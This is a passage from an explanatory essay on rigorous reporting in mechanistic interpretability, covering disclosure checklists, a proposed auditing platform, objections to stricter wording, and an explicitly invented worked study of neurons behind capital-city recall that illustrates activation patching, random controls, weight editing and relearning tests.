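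Agreement was low on some items. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for the kind of claim in the abstract, 0.43 for metric substitution and 0.26 for whether the authors had disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows assumptions are hard to find in current papers. It could equally mean their coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little to judge. The first audit is better evidence, although ten papers picked by hand cannot show how common the problem is in the field.

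### What to disclose

The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on the counts, since a reader who doesn't know them cannot judge the conclusion. Lin and Liu propose five rules, and want the large machine-learning conferences to add them to their submission checklists:

1. Make clear in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only about association.
2. If it is about cause, name the strategy that is supposed to establish it, such as activation patching together with its main assumptions.
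3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the paper, and for each one explain what it means, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, test it, work out how the results would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven items and concentrates more on wording:

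1. Write down the exact quantity measured, for example the change in logit difference after patching one layer's MLP output.
2. Mark whether the method provides evidence of association, intervention or a counterfactual.
3. Mark which of these levels the claim needs.
4. Compare the two. If the claim needs a higher level than the method provides, run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim.
5. List the alternative explanations that remain, such as a probe that has learned the length of a word instead of its meaning.
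6. List what you varied to test robustness, such as prompt templates, random seeds and types of ablation.
7. State the model, language and task to which the result applies, and where it stops.

The second, third and fourth items work only if people agree on the level of each method and verb, and the paper's own codebook suggests that they don't. The other four don't need this agreement, and a researcher who fills them in has already written most of a careful results paragraph.

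Lin and Liu's fourth rule is probably the most useful, because it makes authors commit to something that could turn out wrong. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which is about using complex models to discover mechanisms in science, makes a similar demand. It proposes a "mechanism card" for each claimed mechanism, which must include at least one test that could rule the mechanism out. It also proposes that researchers say when the data cannot distinguish between several mechanisms.

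### A proposal for auditing

Disclosure helps only if somebody checks it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), proposes a system for checking disclosures after publication. It begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A third paper later found both explanations partly correct, but the methods used in the first two papers had made their results impossible to compare directly.

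They propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper, and where reviewing continues as long as people have something to add. Users would develop advice that proves useful into shared guidelines, which they would edit like a Wikipedia page. The third part is a set of tools for tracing each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption turned out to be false, the tools would warn everyone who follows the claim.

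Lan and colleagues illustrate what an audit could find with an imaginary study of a hospital model that flags urgent cases from short descriptions. The study used activation patching to identify the components that recognise a heart attack. The auditors inspect the prompts, check the corruption and reproduce the main plots without finding a problem. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they recalculate the results as a logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect, or a negative one.

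Suppose a patch raises the probability of both labels from 20% to 40% and makes other words less probable. "Urgent" is now twice as probable as before, but still no more probable than "non-urgent". The auditors are right to reject the central claim, because it was about the decision between the two labels. A narrower claim, that these components raise the probability of the word "urgent", would pass the audit.

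The platform is still a plan, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active users it does not yet have. They have built a small tool in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and checks it against ten requirements, such as evidence from ablation and results on new data. A toy explanation met eight but failed the two that required repeating the search with other random seeds and exploring ties when removing components. The tool finds omissions quickly, but it checks whether the text provides evidence, not whether the experiment was sound, and the hospital study would probably have passed most of the same items.

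### Objections to stricter reporting

Some researchers will reply that these verbs are conventions. People who work on probes know that "encodes" often means "a probe can decode it", just as "the circuit" may mean "the circuit we found". Joshi and colleagues largely accept this, and they warn against citing their figures as evidence that findings are unreliable. One paper they mention claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was a stronger claim than its methods supported, but several groups have replicated its results. They worry about readers who do not know the conventions, such as a policymaker who reads only the abstract. Neuroscientists have the same problem. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* gives the mocking example of a researcher who reads Shakespeare in a brain scanner, sees one area respond, and concludes that it "codes for Shakespeare books".

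Specialists evidently don't share a convention for "encodes", since one group of researchers used the word at both ends of the same scale. This weakens the appeal to convention. A writer who likes the word can keep it by defining it in one sentence.

A more practical objection is that a method only needs to work. If a steering vector makes a model refuse harmful requests, it may not matter whether "refusal" is the right name for it. Nanda and colleagues (2025) hold a version of this view and would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. Probes often fail on new kinds of data, and edits can stop working when someone rewords the prompt. Lan and colleagues add that somebody still has to define what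 "works" means.

The objection is sound for a modest claim, such as "Adding this vector raised refusals from 60% to 95% on these 500 prompts." That result is useful without a theory of why it happened, and because the experimenter added the vector, there is little doubt that it caused the increase. A researcher who cares only about the practical result can report it without claiming anything about what the model represents.

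Checklists can also become a ritual, with authors pasting in the same list of assumptions every time and reviewers treating a full set of ticks as proof of quality. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Lan and colleagues warn of a false sense of rigour and want guidelines to serve as "guides, not doctrines". Better questions can help. Asking authors "Which alternative explanation have you not ruled out?" instead of "Did you consider alternatives?" requires an answer that a reviewer can dispute, rather than a tick. Items that require a number, such as the effect of matched random components, are even harder to fill in without doing the work.

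Cautious language can hide good findings. If every abstract says that a component "may play some role", readers cannot tell a strong result from a weak one. Hedging is also a poor way to match words to evidence, because "the block may encode the city" makes the same claim as "the block encodes the city", only with less confidence. Joshi and colleagues did not assign hedged claims a lower level, because they wanted to measure what a skimming reader or a policymaker might take from them. It is better to narrow the claim and then state it firmly. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* points out about the copy-suppression head that a mechanism that fits about three quarters of a well-designed set of prompts is a strong result, and that giving the figure lets readers see this.

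Narrow sentences are longer, harder to remember and less likely to attract attention. A title has no room for a replacement value and a prompt set, but it can still be accurate, for instance by naming the behaviour and the method without claiming where the model stores anything. The abstract has room for a sentence giving the component, the intervention, the prompts and the size of the effect.

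## A worked case, from attribution scan to published sentence

The study in this section and all its numbers are invented. Some researchers want to know how a 24-layer language model names capitals. They write 200 prompts such as "The capital of France is", each about a different country, state or province, and the model gets 98% of them right. They measure the model's output as the logit of the right capital minus the logit of a wrong one. Every capital serves once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. Each corrupted prompt names a third place. If the two answers are "Paris" and "Rome", it might be "The capital of Japan is". The mean logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompts. On the corrupted ones it is 0, because a prompt about Japan favours neither Paris nor Rome.

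The researchers compare two sets of 50 MLP neurons, which they picked using other prompts. Set A contains neurons in layer 5 that respond strongly to place names. Set B contains neurons in layer 22 that had high direct attribution scores.

### The attribution scan

On the 200 prompts, direct logit attribution averages 0.1 for set A and 1.6 for set B. Direct attribution scores add up to the output, so the researchers can write:

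> "On 200 prompts, set B directly contributes 1.6 of the mean logit difference of 4.0, and set A contributes 0.1."

Dropping set A now would be a mistake, because direct attribution counts only what a neuron writes at the last position, and set A could act through later layers. Something similar may have happened on one of the response pairs that Nadaf patched. The final MLP blocks typically had the largest attributions, but the three largest patching effects on that pair came from attention blocks in layers 9, 11 and 14 of 32.

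Attribution patching would have been more likely to pick out set A, because it follows a neuron's influence through later layers. On GPT-2's indirect object task, Zhang and Wang found that the top 20 heads by attribution patching included 19 of the top 20 by activation patching.

The scan also leaves open whether the answer depends on set B, since other components might supply the same 1.6 if B did not.

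### Swapping and restoring activations

The researchers next replace each set's activations at every token position with those from the corrupted prompt. The mean logit difference falls by 2.4 (60%) for set A, which had the lower score, but by only 0.2 (5%) for set B.

Set B may still contribute to the answer in a normal run. If its neurons wrote the same vector on every prompt, their average score would be about zero, because each capital is the right answer as often as the wrong one. Set B's output must therefore depend on the place, and its output for Japan should favour neither Paris nor Rome. Swapping it in should then cost about 1.6 if no later component responded. The actual cost is 0.2, so later components probably made up most of the loss. The researchers can check this by repeating the swap with those components frozen. Until they do, they can say:

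> "Replacing set A's activations with those from a prompt about another place lowers the mean logit difference from 4.0 to 1.6. The same replacement in set B lowers it only to 3.8, possibly because later components compensate."

They then run the test in the other direction. Restoring set A's clean activations in the corrupted run raises the logit difference from 0 to 2.2, a recovery of 55%. The 60% and the 55% are not shares of one total, since they describe the same neurons tested in two directions. If set A's effect simply added to the effect of everything else, the two tests would give the same number. The results of 2.4 and 2.2 are close to that. In a pure AND arrangement, restoring set A alone would have recovered nothing, and in a pure OR arrangement, swapping it out would have cost nothing. The claim can now cover both directions:

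> "Set A's activations affect which capital the model favours. Swapping them removes 60% of the mean logit difference, and restoring them in a corrupted run recovers 55%."

These are averages, and the effect may vary a lot between prompts, since Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across examples of the same task. The researchers should therefore publish the effect on each prompt as well as the mean.

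Another possibility is that any 50 neurons in layer 5 would have done as much.

### Random neurons and a second task

To test this, the researchers draw 100 random sets of 50 neurons from layer 5 and swap each one in the same way. The 95th percentile of the drops is 0.3, an eighth of set A's. Li and Subramani combine a circuit's result with that of a random control set into one number:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

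The same calculation works with logit differences. Using a random set at the 95th percentile, which is a demanding comparison, it gives $(3.7 - 1.6)/4.0 \approx 0.53$. So disturbing set A has a much larger effect than disturbing 50 randomly chosen neurons.

But random neurons are a weak control here, as they were for knowledge neurons, because most of them probably barely activate on these prompts. A fairer control would be other neurons in the same layer that respond just as strongly to place names.

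They also try an unrelated grammar task, on which the clean logit difference is 3.0. Swapping set A lowers it by 0.1, or about 3%. This shows that the model doesn't need set A for everything it does, but it is weak evidence of a special connection with capitals, because the grammar prompts contain few place names and set A may be inactive on them. Prompts such as "The currency of France is" would be a much better test. If swapping set A lowers the logit difference by 60% there as well, the neurons probably carry the identity of the place, and later layers use it for many kinds of fact.

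For now, the researchers can write:

> "Swapping set A's activations lowers the logit difference on capitals by 60%, compared with 7.5% at the 95th percentile of random sets from the same layer. On a grammar task, swapping set A lowers it by 3%."

### Editing several layers

The researchers now edit the MLP output matrix in layer 5, which makes the model give a new, false capital on 96% of the 200 prompts. Edits at five other layers succeed on 90% to 97% of the prompts, so the result at layer 5 doesn't confirm that the model stores capitals there.

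Hase and colleagues list three things that a successful edit at one chosen place cannot show. It cannot show whether edits work better where the evidence of localisation is stronger, whether anyone needs to edit that place to get the change, or whether another place would have been better. The five extra layers answer the last two questions, and the answers count against layer 5. Even if layer 5 had been the only place where an edit worked, the result would have been about the whole layer, because the edit changes the output matrix that all its neurons share. The result supports this sentence:

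> "A weight edit in layer 5 changes the model's answer on 96% of prompts, and edits in five other layers do so on 90% to 97%."

The edit does not strengthen the claim about set A. Training could have put the capitals in layer 5, in another layer or in several.

### Deleting weights and retraining

The researchers test the original weights by zeroing set A's output weights. Accuracy falls from 98% to 35%, or from 196 correct answers to 70. Many of the answers evidently depend on set A's weights. These weights might store the capitals, or they might signal to later layers which place the prompt is about, so that weights elsewhere can supply the capital.

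A relearning test can help here. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrain the altered model on some of the removed facts and test it on the rest, which nobody should be able to work out from the first group. They measure

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the altered model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

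For knowledge from ordinary training, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the model had kept most of its other abilities. Those methods had mostly hidden the facts without removing them.

Following this design, the researchers train briefly on 160 of the capitals, keep set A's output weights at zero throughout, and test the other 40. Accuracy on those 40 rises from about 35% to 80%. If the original model still scores 98% after the same training, the recovery rate is 80/98, or about 82%.

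Deeb and Roger built a test case with similar numbers. They trained the birth dates of invented people into the first half of a model's layers until accuracy reached 98%. They then trained only the second half to hide the dates. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on some of the dates raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The weights originally trained on the dates never changed. Accuracy can therefore fall to 35% without the model losing the facts.

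Guessing is a bigger problem for capitals than for birth dates. A capital is often the best-known city in its country, so the brief training may teach the model to answer with that city. For the invented birth dates, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned them, and it scored at most 31.2% on multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly uses a model retrained from scratch without the removed facts as its standard. Few teams could afford to retrain a large model from scratch, but these researchers can at least check countries such as Australia and Turkey, where the capital is not the largest city. If the model recovers those capitals too, guessing is a less likely explanation.

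How much accuracy returns also depends on the retraining text. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, found that even barely relevant text brought back some of the removed material, and more relevant text tended to bring back more. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with text that has nothing to do with capitals. If accuracy again reaches 80%, then deleting the weights mostly disrupted the later layers, which almost any training could repair.

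There is also a good reason to hold set A's weights at zero. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined models that recovered an erased concept after training on unrelated material. The weights had moved almost entirely back along the direction of the erasure. In the capitals study, training could likewise have partly rebuilt set A, and the recovery would then have been weaker evidence about the other weights. With set A out of action, the researchers can write:

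> "Deleting set A's output weights lowers accuracy from 98% to 35%. Brief training on other capitals, with those weights held at zero, raises accuracy on held-out capitals to 80%. Other weights can supply many of the capitals, unless the model is guessing."

This still doesn't show whether set A held a second copy of the capitals or only helped the model retrieve a copy stored elsewhere. It also doesn't show that set A stored the 20% that did not come back, because retraining can fail to recover facts that are still in the weights.

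### The abstract and its review

Suppose the researchers had written their abstract after the edit to layer 5, before they tried any other layer:

> "We identify the neurons that store capital cities in a language model, and confirm through targeted editing that they are necessary and sufficient for recalling them."

Almost every part of this sentence conflicts with a later result or goes beyond the evidence. The model still gives 70 right answers without set A's output weights, so the neurons are not necessary for those. Restoring them recovers only 55% of the logit difference, so they are not sufficient for all of it either. The edits confirm nothing about set A. A corrected version reads:

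> "In one language model, we swapped the activations of 50 early MLP neurons between prompts about different places. On average over 200 prompts, this removed 60% of the logit difference between right and wrong capitals, and restoring the original activations recovered 55%. When we deleted these neurons' output weights and briefly retrained the model on other capitals, it named 80% of held-out capitals, so we do not claim that these neurons store the capitals."

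Joshi and colleagues cite two papers as good examples of careful wording. One uses verbs that describe what a method does, and the other reports how well a system performs. The corrected abstract uses similar wording, with "swapping removes" and "restoring recovers".

For the limitations paragraph, the researchers can start from three assumptions that Lin and Liu identify behind activation patching. The first is that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. This is false here, because 40% of the logit difference survives the swap, but the corrected abstract no longer needs it. The other two are that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway and that the output measure captures the property of interest. The paragraph could read:

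> "We did not test whether swapping these activations activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. If it does, the 60% overstates the neurons' normal role. The logit difference compares only two capitals, so it may miss changes in the model's other answers. Our results are averages for one model and one wording. The neurons may also matter for other facts about places, which our grammar task could not test. The retraining result comes from only 40 capitals, and the model may have guessed some of them."

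A reviewer who receives the first version should ask:

1. What did you replace the activations with, and at which token positions?
2. Why "the" neurons? If you exclude these 50 and search again, do you find another set that works as well?
3. How large is the drop for other neurons that respond just as strongly to place names, and what is the largest drop for any random set?
4. On how many of the 200 prompts did the model stop giving the right answer? An average cannot support "necessary".
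5. What happens to currencies, languages and other facts about the same places when you swap these neurons?
6. Did you try the same edit at other layers? If it works there too, what does the edit confirm?
7. What else does the model lose when you delete the neurons' output weights?
8. Do the deleted capitals come back after training on other capitals, and could a model that never knew them do as well?
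9. Which assumption behind the patching result did you test, and what would be left of your conclusion if it were false?
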